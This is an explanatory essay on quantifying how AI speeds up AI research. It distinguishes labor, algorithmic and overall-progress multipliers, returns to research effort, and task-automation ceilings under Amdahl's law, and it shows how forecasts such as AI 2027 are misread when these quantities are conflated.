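Suppose a company wants its algorithms to keep improving at twice their old pace, and its research effort without AI doubles every year. It needs a multiplier of 2 at the start, 4 after one year and 64 after five. The multiplier has to double every year because the research now gets harder by two years' worth in each calendar year, while the company's staff and compute provide only one year's worth of extra effort.

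A rising multiplier may also only maintain the existing trend. In METR's simpler model, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035 as at the start of 2026. Over nine years, that is an average increase of only 1.9- to 2.4-fold a year, close to the yearly doubling in the example. In the model, the number of human researchers doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and compute growth also slows. Part of AI's growing contribution offsets these slowdowns. Algorithmic efficiency still improves very fast in the simulations, but more slowly than an exponential trend.

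### When better AI adds research effort

So far, the multiplier has come from outside the Jones equation. In reality, better algorithms make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run, which raises the multiplier and produces still better algorithms. Suppose that each time S doubles, this effect alone multiplies research effort by 2^λ. The growth rate is R / S^β, so it changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β) with each doubling. The strength of the feedback is the ratio λ/β, and there are three possibilities:

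- If the ratio is zero, AI's contribution doesn't grow, and the speedup fades as in the table.
- If it is between 0 and 1, AI's contribution grows, but not fast enough to keep up with the increasing difficulty by itself. As long as staff and compute keep growing at their old rate, the pace settles at 1/(1 − ratio) times its old value. At a ratio of one half, progress stays twice as fast.
- If it is above 1, each doubling of S comes sooner than the last, even if staff and compute stop growing.

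When a company has fully automated its research, this ratio is usually called the "returns to research effort", or r. Full automation makes the third possibility much more plausible because every improvement then adds to the whole research workforce. For example, if software becomes twice as efficient to run, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

In historical data, r is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of research labor. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the growth rates of software and research labor in several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring research labor by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research labor was growing, which puts r above 1. An r above 1 is the condition for what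 they call a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without extra computing power.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only the last is entirely above 1.

Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. The calculation assumes full automation from the start, a constant r, and no bottlenecks from compute or data.

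The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed also depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers multiplies research effort by about 2.6. This seems too high, given that the AI Futures Model raises parallel coding labor to a power of only about 0.5. If λ were 0.5 and r were still 1.4, a tenfold acceleration would take about 3.7 years instead of 17 months. It would also require software to improve 17-million-fold (24 doublings), compared with about 500-fold in Chan and colleagues' calculation, and progress might well reach a limit before then.

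The true r may be lower than the estimates, which credit researchers with some gains that depended on growing compute. This makes them too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. On the other hand, the estimates could be too low because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. They also treat greater ability as equivalent to more researchers, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

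The AI Futures Project has become less confident that r is above 1. AI 2027's takeoff model used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which made each doubling of the multiplier take 64 to 78% as long as the one before. (Chan and colleagues' 76% is for doublings of software, which is equivalent to 82% for doublings of the multiplier.) The December 2025 model's figures are for a narrower case, in which research taste improves but coding and compute do not. With the model's median parameters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as AI 2027's model. Progress in the full model would be faster than these figures imply, because compute grows and coding improves.

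### How strong is the feedback today?

Companies haven't fully automated AI research, so r describes a situation that doesn't exist yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the present feedback by multiplying three quantities:

- how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort (about 1%, if both have been tripling every year)
- how much more efficient algorithms raise AI capability, using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index
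- how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on the index

They have almost no direct evidence for the third quantity, so they calculate how large it would have to be for progress to accelerate by itself. They find that each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and made them 4 times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, the figure from Anthropic's survey. That is a productivity gain of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

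A fourfold gain in staff productivity is closer to an M_L of 4, which by Greenblatt's exponent means only about 2.1 times as much research effort, or 5% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

However, the threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a figure that covers only pretraining, the main stage of training a language model. Using Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year for all algorithmic progress, with the same growth in research effort, would lower the threshold to about 7%. The 9% figure would then be above it and the 5% figure below it. So the feedback may already be strong enough, although the 5% figure, which comes from the more careful conversion, suggests it isn't.

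Cunningham and colleagues also expect that the feedback is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. Even if the feedback stayed at 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%, the ratio of the two would be 0.6, and the formula for the middle case implies that algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as before.

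### Why an acceleration could stop

An acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then end. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and say it could happen if AI improves only some of the algorithms that go into a model. Suppose training has two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient. The compute needed for training falls to 55% of its old level, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that process became infinitely efficient, the total gain would only reach 2-fold, so progress would stall unless AI began to improve the other process too.

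Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, further work can at most double its speed. AI may help most with tasks like this, where researchers can easily measure success, and less with finding new model designs.

AI might also get much better at research without improving as quickly at other work. The feedback depends only on the abilities useful for improving algorithms, so faster algorithmic progress could continue without a matching acceleration in the wider economy.

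More capable AI also creates a slower feedback loop by bringing in revenue, which pays for the chips and data that lead to still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops can add to an acceleration, or even produce one without faster research. M_A and estimates of r both leave these loops out because they hold compute fixed.

Training time may limit the fastest accelerations. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the ninth doubling of software takes about two weeks, but training runs can currently take three months or more. A company could keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, or use more efficient methods to finish training sooner, but it isn't clear how much either would help. In summer 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model to account for the training needed to apply software improvements, and very fast takeoffs became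 less likely in the model.

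## How does a multiplier compare with the fraction of tasks automated?

Some takeoff models start with the task fraction, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and calculate the speedup from it. Under simple assumptions, a task fraction of 90% makes research labor at most 10 times as productive, algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast, and overall progress about 2.3 times as fast.

### Where the fraction enters

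Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from making the switch and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The model repeats a loop:

1. The effective compute in the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. In Davidson's best guess, doing all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20%.
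2. The task fraction, together with the compute available for running AI systems, determines how much research labor there is.
3. Research labor and experiment compute produce better algorithms, which get harder to find over time.
4. Better algorithms, better chips and more spending increase the effective compute in the next training run.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* shows that the second and third steps use a CES function, the form that earlier sections used for labor and compute. The model has a separate CES function for each of software research, hardware research, and the production of goods and services.

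The fraction of tasks automated therefore affects research labor first, and the limits on turning labor into progress still apply. In Davidson's best-guess simulation, going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% takes about 5 years with AI's help, compared with about 12 years with human effort alone. AI makes progress over this period about 2.4 times faster on average, even though it can do every task by the end. That average is closest to M_P, but it also includes AI's effects on chip design and on the economy that pays for the chips.

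Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, links compute to tasks in a similar way. Past a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do them all. The model then calculates how many "digital workers" the available compute can supply for each task.

In GATE, however, digital workers produce economic output, and the pace of software research depends on how much money goes into it. Automating half of all tasks speeds up algorithmic progress only if it leads to more investment. The GATE paper defends this as a simplification that avoids tracking human and AI researchers separately. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that it makes takeoff less aggressive, and they prefer Davidson's approach, in which better software directly increases the amount of research. Automating the same fraction of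 tasks can therefore speed up research a lot in Davidson's model but have no direct effect on its speed in GATE.

### The most that partial automation can do for labor

If AI does half of all research tasks, in unlimited quantity, and researchers move to the other half, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. AI can at least double the work done on its own tasks, so research labor produces at least twice as much as before.

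The total can be higher if extra work on AI's tasks makes up for limited work on the others. For example, very thorough debugging might leave people with fewer confusing results to interpret. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ (sigma), measures how easily work on one task can replace work on another. It is a different quantity from the elasticity between labor and experiment compute, although the algebra is the same.

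To find the ceiling, start with one unit of work on every task and a total output of 1. With a CES function and σ below 1, output is

(average over all tasks of work^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Because ρ is negative, the terms for AI's tasks shrink to zero as AI does more and more of them. That leaves a fraction 1 − f of the tasks, each with 1/(1 − f) units of human work, so

ceiling = [(1 − f) × (1/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ) = (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ))

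| Tasks AI can do (f) | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The σ = 0 column follows Amdahl's law. When σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, so extra work on the automated tasks adds nothing and the whole gain comes from people concentrating on the remaining tasks. Davidson's best guess is σ = 2/3, which is why Davidson gives a range of about 2 to 8 for the effect of automating half of research tasks.

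Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Modelers have used values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily capital replaces labor in the wider economy. GATE uses 0.61 but allows anything from 0.17 to 0.83. When 90% of tasks are automated, that range gives a ceiling between 16 and about 760,000, so the fraction alone is a poor guide to the ceiling.

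The last few tasks to be automated affect the ceiling most. At σ = 0, going from 90% to 99% automation raises it tenfold, as much as going from 0% to 90%. An error of a few percentage points in the fraction automated therefore matters much more near the end of automation than at the start.

The formula also assumes people can change tasks. *GATE* has an alternative setting in which workers must stay on their original task. Human labor on the remaining tasks then doesn't increase, which divides the ceiling by 1/(1 − f). With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling falls from 100 to 10 at σ = 1/2, and at σ = 0 there is no gain.

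### From 90% of tasks to faster progress

At σ = 0, automating 90% of tasks makes labor up to 10 times as productive. If every researcher used to spend 90% of the day on tasks that AI now does instantly, each gets through the remaining work 10 times as fast, so M_L is 10. With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, M_A is 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

The final step requires the software share. In a September 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. If the share is one half and training compute grows as usual, M_P is about 2.3.

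The result is lower if different people did the different tasks. Nine-tenths of the staff would then have to join the other tenth, so the remaining work would have 10 times as many people rather than people working 10 times as fast. If effective labor grows only with the square root of the number of people working in parallel, the gain is equivalent to an M_L of 3.2, which gives an M_A of 1.9 and an M_P of 1.4. Davidson's model includes a similar penalty for parallel labor, which Davidson ranks third among the parameters that most affect takeoff speed.

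Making overall progress 10 times faster would take much more automation. With the same software share and exponent, M_A would have to be 19 and M_L about 210. Even with no penalty for parallel labor, AI would have to do at least 99.5% of research tasks at σ = 0, or 93% at σ = 1/2.

### Having enough AI labor

All these ceilings assume unlimited AI labor. *Efficiency vs Capability*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI, examines what happens when AI labor is limited. It uses "capability" for the share of research tasks AI can do and "efficiency" for how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

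The formula is simplest at σ = 1/2. If the company's AI systems can do X times as much work as its human staff, total labor output is

1 / (f²/X + (1 − f)²)

This holds as long as AI can do more of each automated task than people do of each remaining one. Otherwise it makes sense for people to help with the automated tasks too, and the total is 1 + X.

| AI labor, relative to human staff | Output with 50% of tasks automated | Output with 90% of tasks automated |
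|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3.2 | 5 |
| 100 times | 4.0 | 55 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 100 |

When half its tasks are automated, a company gains little from increasing its AI labor from 4 to 100 times its human staff, because the tasks left to humans already limit its output. When 90% are automated, the same increase makes research labor 11 times as productive. But if AI labor stays at 4 times the human staff, going from 50% to 90% automation only raises output from 3.2 to 5, because the same AI labor has to cover more tasks.

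With a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips, progress therefore keeps accelerating only if both AI's efficiency and the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks rise faster than the difficulty of research. Tadepalli expresses each as a return to research, like r in the previous section.

The central estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At that value, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain that sustained acceleration requires. The baseline estimate for capability is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At that value, each doubling of research effort shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling about 11-fold at σ = 0.61.

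Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, so extending AI to more kinds of tasks may be less of an obstacle than the cost of running enough AI systems. *Efficiency vs Capability* warns against treating 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and come from different periods. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the variation in whether an explosion occurs.

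The capability estimate is also indirect, since nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers the task fraction from METR's time horizons by assuming that an AI system can do every task up to some length and no longer ones. Combined with data on how long tasks take, this assumption implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If some short tasks stay difficult, perhaps because they require knowledge that is hard to write down, the fraction will rise more slowly.

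Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute. It can show whether AI labor grows fast enough to sustain an acceleration, but a shortage of that compute could still prevent one.

### Does the slowest task set the limit?

The Amdahl objection to large multipliers is that one unautomated task taking 10% of researchers' time caps the speedup at 10. This is the entry for σ = 0 and f = 90% in the first table. The cap is higher if other work can partly replace the unautomated task, and at σ = 1/2 it would be 100.

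Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better choices of experiment can make up for slow implementation. Their argument doesn't depend on σ. If implementation takes half of researchers' time, choosing experiments instantly could at most double the pace. But if the experiments AI chooses are also three times as valuable, progress is at least three times as fast.

A task model can't easily represent an AI that is much better than people at a task. Its fraction measures what AI can do in place of people, so it doesn't rise when an AI that already matches people at a task improves further. *Efficiency vs Capability* counts better-than-human choices as more output on one task, and the remaining human tasks still limit how much that output helps. The AI Futures Model instead multiplies all experiment throughput by research taste, so the remaining human tasks don't limit the gain from better taste.

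The right treatment depends on whether better choices reduce how often the slow step has to happen. If researchers run 20 experiments for every useful discovery, an AI that needed only two would make research 10 times as productive without speeding up any experiment. The reply to Amdahl works in this case. But every discovery still needs at least one experiment, so if discoveries stay equally valuable, the gain from better choices can't exceed a factor of 20.

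Amdahl's law applies to steps that every improvement must go through, however well researchers choose their experiments. Davidson mentions people continuing to approve decisions that involve ethics, safety or the law. If each improvement needs a week of human review and the reviewers can't work in parallel, AI can't produce more than one approved improvement a week, though it could still make each one bigger.

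Davidson also describes an extreme view on which no amount of cognitive labor could make AI progress more than 2 or 3 times faster. By Amdahl's law, steps that AI can't shorten would have to take up a third to a half of the process today. Waiting for experiments might take up that much of the process, but AI could shorten some of the waiting. Davidson also notes that many improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts and tools, don't need large experiments.

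Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that there is "some truth" in the Amdahl objection. They still expect large multipliers because they think the best possible experiment selection is at least 1,000 times as good as that of the top human researchers. They believe this because they see no sign of sharply diminishing returns among the best humans, which is weak evidence about abilities so far beyond the human range. Predictions of a multiplier of 25 or 250 therefore still need evidence that AI's research taste can become that good.

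### Which tasks count, and for how much?

The fraction of tasks automated also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Of the 96 METR tasks that Tadepalli uses to estimate task lengths, 81 take a skilled person four hours or less, but the other 15 account for 74% of the total hours. An AI that could do only those 81 tasks would have automated 84% of the tasks but 26% of the hours. At σ = 0, the first figure gives a labor ceiling of 6.4 and the second gives 1.35.

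Weighting tasks by the hours they take is better for calculating a labor speedup, because it measures how much time automation frees up. The formula above needs hour weights, and *Efficiency vs Capability* uses them. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, because the aim is to describe the whole economy. The same AI system can automate very different fractions of AI research and of the economy. Davidson suggests that by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it may already have automated about 40% of AI research.

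The date of the weights also matters, because people stop spending time on a task once AI takes it over. If a company automated half its research and moved everyone to the other half, a survey weighted by current staff time would put AI's share of the work near zero, while weights from before the change would put it at 50%. Davidson's 2020 weights avoid this problem, although they become less relevant as the economy changes.

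New tasks can push the fraction in the opposite direction. Suppose a team does 100 hours of research a week by hand, then starts using AI to make extra charts and run extra checks. These would have taken people another 300 hours, and nobody would have bothered with them before. AI now does 75% of the team's work, which would give a fourfold speedup under Amdahl's law. But the original research still takes 100 hours, so the correct fraction to use in Amdahl's law is zero. The extra charts and checks may be worth something, but much less than 300 hours of the team's time.

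Fixing the list of tasks in advance solves this problem but leaves out valuable new work, including work that only people can do. GATE omits new tasks, and Davidson acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks.

AI companies are better placed to measure the fraction because they can see what their staff do. According to *Efficiency vs Capability*, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one is, but has published only aggregate results. Completion rates like OpenAI's instead measure how often AI agents succeed at the tasks people give them.

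### From coding tasks to a coding speedup

The AI Futures Model uses a task fraction only for coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. In the model, AI also keeps getting more efficient at tasks it can already do, so the model includes both of the improvements that Tadepalli distinguishes.

The model divides human coders and the compute for running AI coders among the tasks in whatever way produces the most. It then combines the tasks using a σ of 1/3, which makes them fairly hard to substitute for one another, and raises the total to a power of about 0.5 as the penalty for parallel work. With unlimited AI labor, the resulting speedup in coding is

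(1 − f)^(−1.5 × 0.5) = (1 − f)^(−0.75)

Automating half of coding tasks therefore speeds up coding by at most 1.7 times, and automating 90% by at most 5.6 times. At 98% the limit is 19 times, and at 99% it is 32. To predict the speedup when nearly all tasks are automated, a forecaster would have to know the fraction very precisely.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project began working mainly in the other direction. It now uses estimates of present coding uplift, and of how quickly that uplift is growing, to work out how automation depends on capability and therefore when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone.

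Previously, the model used METR's time horizons to set the capability level for this milestone. The forecasters weren't sure which time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They also disagreed about how much time horizon growth would speed up, which could change the forecast a lot. They are less uncertain about the coding uplift that the milestone requires. They still give some weight to time horizons, and now also to a new method based on AI companies' revenue.

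Kokotajlo's median estimate is that uplift minus 1, the part of the speedup that comes from AI, doubles every 5 months. On this trend, uplift rises from 2 now to 3 in five months and 5 in ten. It reaches 20, the level Kokotajlo expects for the Automated Coder, after 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This is the project's simplified calculation. In the full model, growth speeds up somewhat as the milestone approaches.

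The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If those estimates are taken at face value, uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the Mythos Preview model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further out of respect for other researchers' judgment. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is still right. But if the exaggeration has grown along with the excitement about AI, the true doubling time is longer.

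Starting from uplift avoids listing and weighting every coding task, but it still doesn't give the pace of progress. Lifland recalled a ceiling of about 15 for unlimited coding labor. With that ceiling and the model's median ρ of −0.155, making coding labor 20 times as productive gives an M_A of about 2.4 if research taste stays the same. At a software share of one half, M_P would be about 1.7.

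## What goes wrong when the three quantities are mixed up?

In AI 2027, a single system, the superhuman coder, speeds up different things by very different amounts. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that it makes coding about 100 times faster and algorithmic progress 5 times faster. Suppose effective compute was previously growing by one order of magnitude (tenfold) a year and the software share, s, was 1/2. Algorithms and training compute then each contributed half an order of magnitude a year. The superhuman coder raises the algorithmic contribution to 2.5 orders of magnitude a year. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, the total is 3 orders of magnitude a year, so the overall speedup, M_P, is 3. If training compute is frozen, M_P is 2.5.

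AI 2027 doesn't give a labor speedup (M_L) for this system. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, an algorithmic speedup (M_A) of 5 corresponds to an M_L of about 19. So "100 times", "19 times", "5 times" and "3 times" could all describe the same AI system at the same time.

### Using one speedup in place of another

The table shows how the forecast changes when someone uses one of these numbers where another belongs. All the figures are for the pace when the superhuman coder arrives and don't cover whether that pace lasts.

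| Calculation | Factors of ten a year | Yearly growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, training compute growing | 3 | 1,000-fold |
| Correct, training compute frozen | 2.5 | 320-fold |
| Applies the 5 to all progress | 5 | 100,000-fold |
| Uses the M_L of 19 as M_A | 10 | 10-billion-fold |
| Uses the 100 for coding as M_L | 6.8 | 6-million-fold |
| Uses the 5 as M_L | 1.7 | 50-fold |
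| Uses the M_P of 3 as M_A | 2 | 100-fold |

Better algorithms don't make a company's training runs grow 5 times faster, so applying the 5 to all progress is a mistake. If a capability needs 5 more factors of ten of effective compute, this mistake leads to a forecast of one year instead of 20 months.

Treating a labor speedup as an algorithmic speedup also exaggerates the acceleration, because it ignores the limits set by experiment compute. The error shrinks with smaller speedups but is still large. An M_L of 4 gives an M_P of about 1.6, but treating that 4 as M_A gives an M_P of 2.5. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a commentary on AI 2027, points out that automating 80% of engineers' work wouldn't be nearly enough to reach AI 2027's multiplier of 5. Greenblatt's exponent gives a similar answer. If nothing can substitute for the remaining 20%, automating 80% of all research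 work gives an M_L of at most 5, and therefore an M_A of at most 2.4. An M_A of 5 would require automating about 95%, unless AI also improved research taste.

A labor figure can still be useful as an upper limit on progress, even without conversion. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that AI's feedback on its own progress was too weak to sustain an acceleration. They used the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey and did not discount it for limited compute, but doing so would have strengthened their conclusion.

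Coding speed also differs from both M_L and the amount of code people write. Kwa shows that Anthropic's 8-fold rise in code per person is compatible with very different increases in coding speed, because people change how they spend their time. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code is a poor substitute for their other work (an elasticity of 0.5), they now spend 17% of their time coding, so they must be writing code 23 times faster. If it is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), they spend 83% of their time coding and write it 4.8 times faster. M_L is nearly the same in the two cases, at 2.75 and 2.91.

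Kwa therefore prefers to estimate M_L from code output. Putting the coding speeds into the simple square-root formula instead would give 4.8 in one case and 2.2 in the other. The estimate from output still assumes researchers divide their time sensibly.

### Discounting twice

Mixing up the quantities can also make AI's effect look too small. AI 2027's multiplier of 5 already allows for time spent waiting on experiments, which is why it is 5 and not 100. A reader who knows that limited compute holds research back might mistake it for a labor speedup and convert it to 5^0.55, or about 2.4, which makes M_P about 1.7 instead of 3. With frozen compute, the same mistake gives an M_P of 1.2, so the superhuman coder seems to make hardly any difference.

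The software share can cause the same problem. If someone assumes that an M_P of 3 covers only algorithms and converts it again, they get 2.

The right multiplier also depends on which time estimate the forecaster is dividing. AI 2027's median of four years from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, leaving aside the chance that one system is both, is for humans working on software with fixed compute. The right divisor is therefore M_A, which gives a little under 10 months if it stays at 5. Dividing by the M_P of 3 gives 16 months, which is too long because M_P includes the contribution of growing training runs and the four-year estimate does not. If the forecast instead starts from years of ordinary AI progress, including bigger training runs, M_P is the correct divisor.

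Confusing a pace with an amount also causes errors. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that, at constant compute, "10x algorithmic progress" gives 5 times the overall improvement. This is correct if "10x" refers to the pace of progress and s is 1/2. It would be wrong if "10x" referred to an amount, because algorithms that are 10 times as efficient give 10 times the effective compute on the same chips. In the running example, that is one ordinary year's progress.

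### Faster than which world?

AI 2027's baseline for 2027 includes the staff and compute projected for that year. Suppose that growth in staff and compute would have doubled research effort between 2025 and 2027 anyway, and that this doubling was needed just to keep algorithms improving at their old pace. A multiplier of 5 then means that algorithms improve 5 times faster than before. Multiplying the 5 by 2 would be a mistake, because the baseline already includes the doubling. The resulting multiplier of 10 would give 5.5 factors of ten a year instead of 3.

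Kwa describes a 5.1-fold rise in research effort, partly due to extra compute, as AI R&D progress going "5.1x faster". This could easily be confused with AI 2027's multiplier of 5, but AI 2027 would include the extra compute in the baseline, which leaves a multiplier of 2.

The pace of research without AI, which the multiplier is measured against, also changes over time. According to Second Thoughts, research in AI 2027 eventually goes 2,500 times faster, "a decade's worth of progress every day or so". A footnote explains that the comparison is with future research without AI, not with research today. By then, improvements may be much harder to find. If humans alone would be progressing at a tenth of today's pace, a multiplier of 2,500 means research goes 250 times faster than today, and a decade of progress at today's pace would take about two weeks rather than a day or so.

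AI 2027 used several baselines, which differed in the AI tools they allowed. The baseline in its survey of researchers excluded AI from after 2022, the one for the figures beside the scenario excluded AI from after 2023, and the one in the takeoff forecast excluded AI from after 2024. Lifland called the mismatch confusing. One reader thought most people would assume that the baseline for the figures beside the scenario included no AI at all, though Lifland doubted that many were seriously misled.

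The choice of baseline made little difference at the time because early AI tools didn't help much. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives an average multiplier of 1.09 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on six people's estimates with GPT-2 set to 1. The choice matters more as the tools in the baseline improve. If AI tools in 2026 already make algorithms improve 1.27 times faster, as Greenblatt's estimate of M_L implies, a system with a multiplier of 5 over no AI has a multiplier of only 3.9 over those tools.

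For the same reason, it is usually wrong to multiply the uplifts of successive models. AI 2027 gives its superhuman coder a multiplier of 5 and its superhuman AI researcher a multiplier of 25. Both numbers compare AI with no AI, so progress with the researcher is 25 times as fast as with no AI, not 125 times, and 5 times as fast as with the coder. Anthropic's staff put their productivity uplift at about 2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and later at about 4 with Mythos Preview. If both figures compare AI with no AI, the total uplift is about 4, not 8. Multiplying would be right only if the 4 were the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview.

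### Apparent disagreements and apparent agreements

Kwa estimated that Anthropic's coding agents could make its researchers 2.83 times as productive. Anthropic said that AI's effect was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa thinks these statements probably describe different quantities. An M_L of 2.83 gives an M_A of 1.77 and, at s = 1/2, an M_P of 1.4, so both statements could be true. Kwa and Anthropic may still disagree, because Anthropic hasn't published its method, and if it meant M_A, 1.77 is only barely "well short" of 2.

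Mixing up the quantities can also make progress look ahead of a forecast when it isn't. AI 2027 forecasts that AI will make software research 1.9 times faster by the end of 2026, and the Opus 4.6 survey, from early that year, had a median of 2. But the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains that the survey was about coding, and that limited compute makes the speedup for research as a whole much smaller.

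The two can be put on the same scale by assuming that coding takes half of researchers' time and that AI helps with nothing else. Under Cobb-Douglas, making coding 2 times faster then gives an M_L of 1.4 and an M_A of 1.2. An M_A of 1.9 requires an M_L of 3.2, which means making coding about 10 times faster. These conversions are rough, but the choice of exponent alone can't explain a gap between 2 and 10.

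Even people who agree on a multiplier's value and meaning can expect different effects from it. A member of the AI Futures Project gave 1.8 as the group's median for coding uplift at the start of 2026, meaning that AI help was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many software engineers. In the group's model, that is equivalent to engineers working 1.34 times as fast, the square root of 1.8. Another modeler in the discussion would raise 1.8 to a power between 0.1 and 0.3 instead, which gives engineers working only 1.06 to 1.19 times as fast.

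### Do people really confuse them?

There is some direct evidence that people mix up these quantities, though it comes from small groups and online discussions. Soon after AI 2027 came out, one reader argued that it badly underestimated current AI, because it put the research speedup at 1.13 for April 2025 and the reader thought it was around 2. The reader cited a researcher who claimed to get 2 to 10 times as much done, partly on projects that would otherwise never have started, and the head of an 80-person company who said engineering was no longer a bottleneck. These reports describe how much work people get done, so they are evidence about M_L. Even an M_L of 2 would make M_A only about 1.5, and the 2-to-10 figure probably overstates M_L because it includes work that wasn't worth doing by hand.

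Lifland replied with a survey, conducted mostly in late 2024, in which four researchers at leading AI companies put the speedup for their whole company at about 1.1 to 1.2. With a fifth researcher included, the answers ranged from just over 1.05 to 2, with a median of 1.2. The survey asked for the current "productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress", which should have meant M_A. But judging by the other answers, Lifland thought at least two people hadn't understood the difference between labor and overall progress. Lifland also suspected that researchers generally don't reduce the number enough when they convert a labor multiplier into one for overall progress.

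If everyone had answered with a labor speedup, a median of 1.2 would correspond to an M_A of about 1.1. The scenario's figure for December 2024 was lower, at 1.05. Lifland explained that the authors had probably estimated it mostly independently of the survey, and that the different baselines and their own views also contributed to the difference. The reader reasonably objected to large corrections like this, since some respondents may already have allowed for limited compute. Correcting their answers again would discount them twice, as in the superhuman coder example. Lifland said a smaller correction would be appropriate if the survey asked people to explain their reasoning and counted only those who clearly understood the conversion.

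Even differences this small affect whether a forecast seems to be on schedule. The reader calculated that a current speedup of 1.33 would put reality about seven months ahead of AI 2027. If 1.33 is a labor speedup, M_A is about 1.17. The scenario's M_A was 1.13 for April 2025 and 1.21 for August, so reality would be only a month or two ahead.

In another discussion, someone reported that AI assistants were making research engineers more than 3 times faster, and argued that this must already be showing up in AI progress. One reply rejected the idea that algorithmic progress was 3 times faster, and guessed that coding 3 times faster might speed it up by 30%. Another gave reasons to expect a smaller effect on AI progress: AI helps less with work other than engineering, experiments need compute, and about half of AI progress comes from bigger training runs. The first person then explained that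 the figure was for coding, and that an engineer who reported a threefold speedup now spent more time waiting for experiments.

The disagreement mostly disappeared once they were talking about the same quantity, although some still doubted that coding was 3 times faster. The table shows how much the meaning of "3 times faster" matters, again assuming that coding takes half of researchers' time and s is 1/2.

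| What is 3 times faster | M_A | M_P |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| Everything researchers do | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 | 2 |
| AI progress overall | 5 | 3 |

The guess of 30% is close to the 35% in the first row. A careful definition doesn't always prevent the confusion. METR defined what it meant by a threefold acceleration, but some forecasters still seem to have read it differently.

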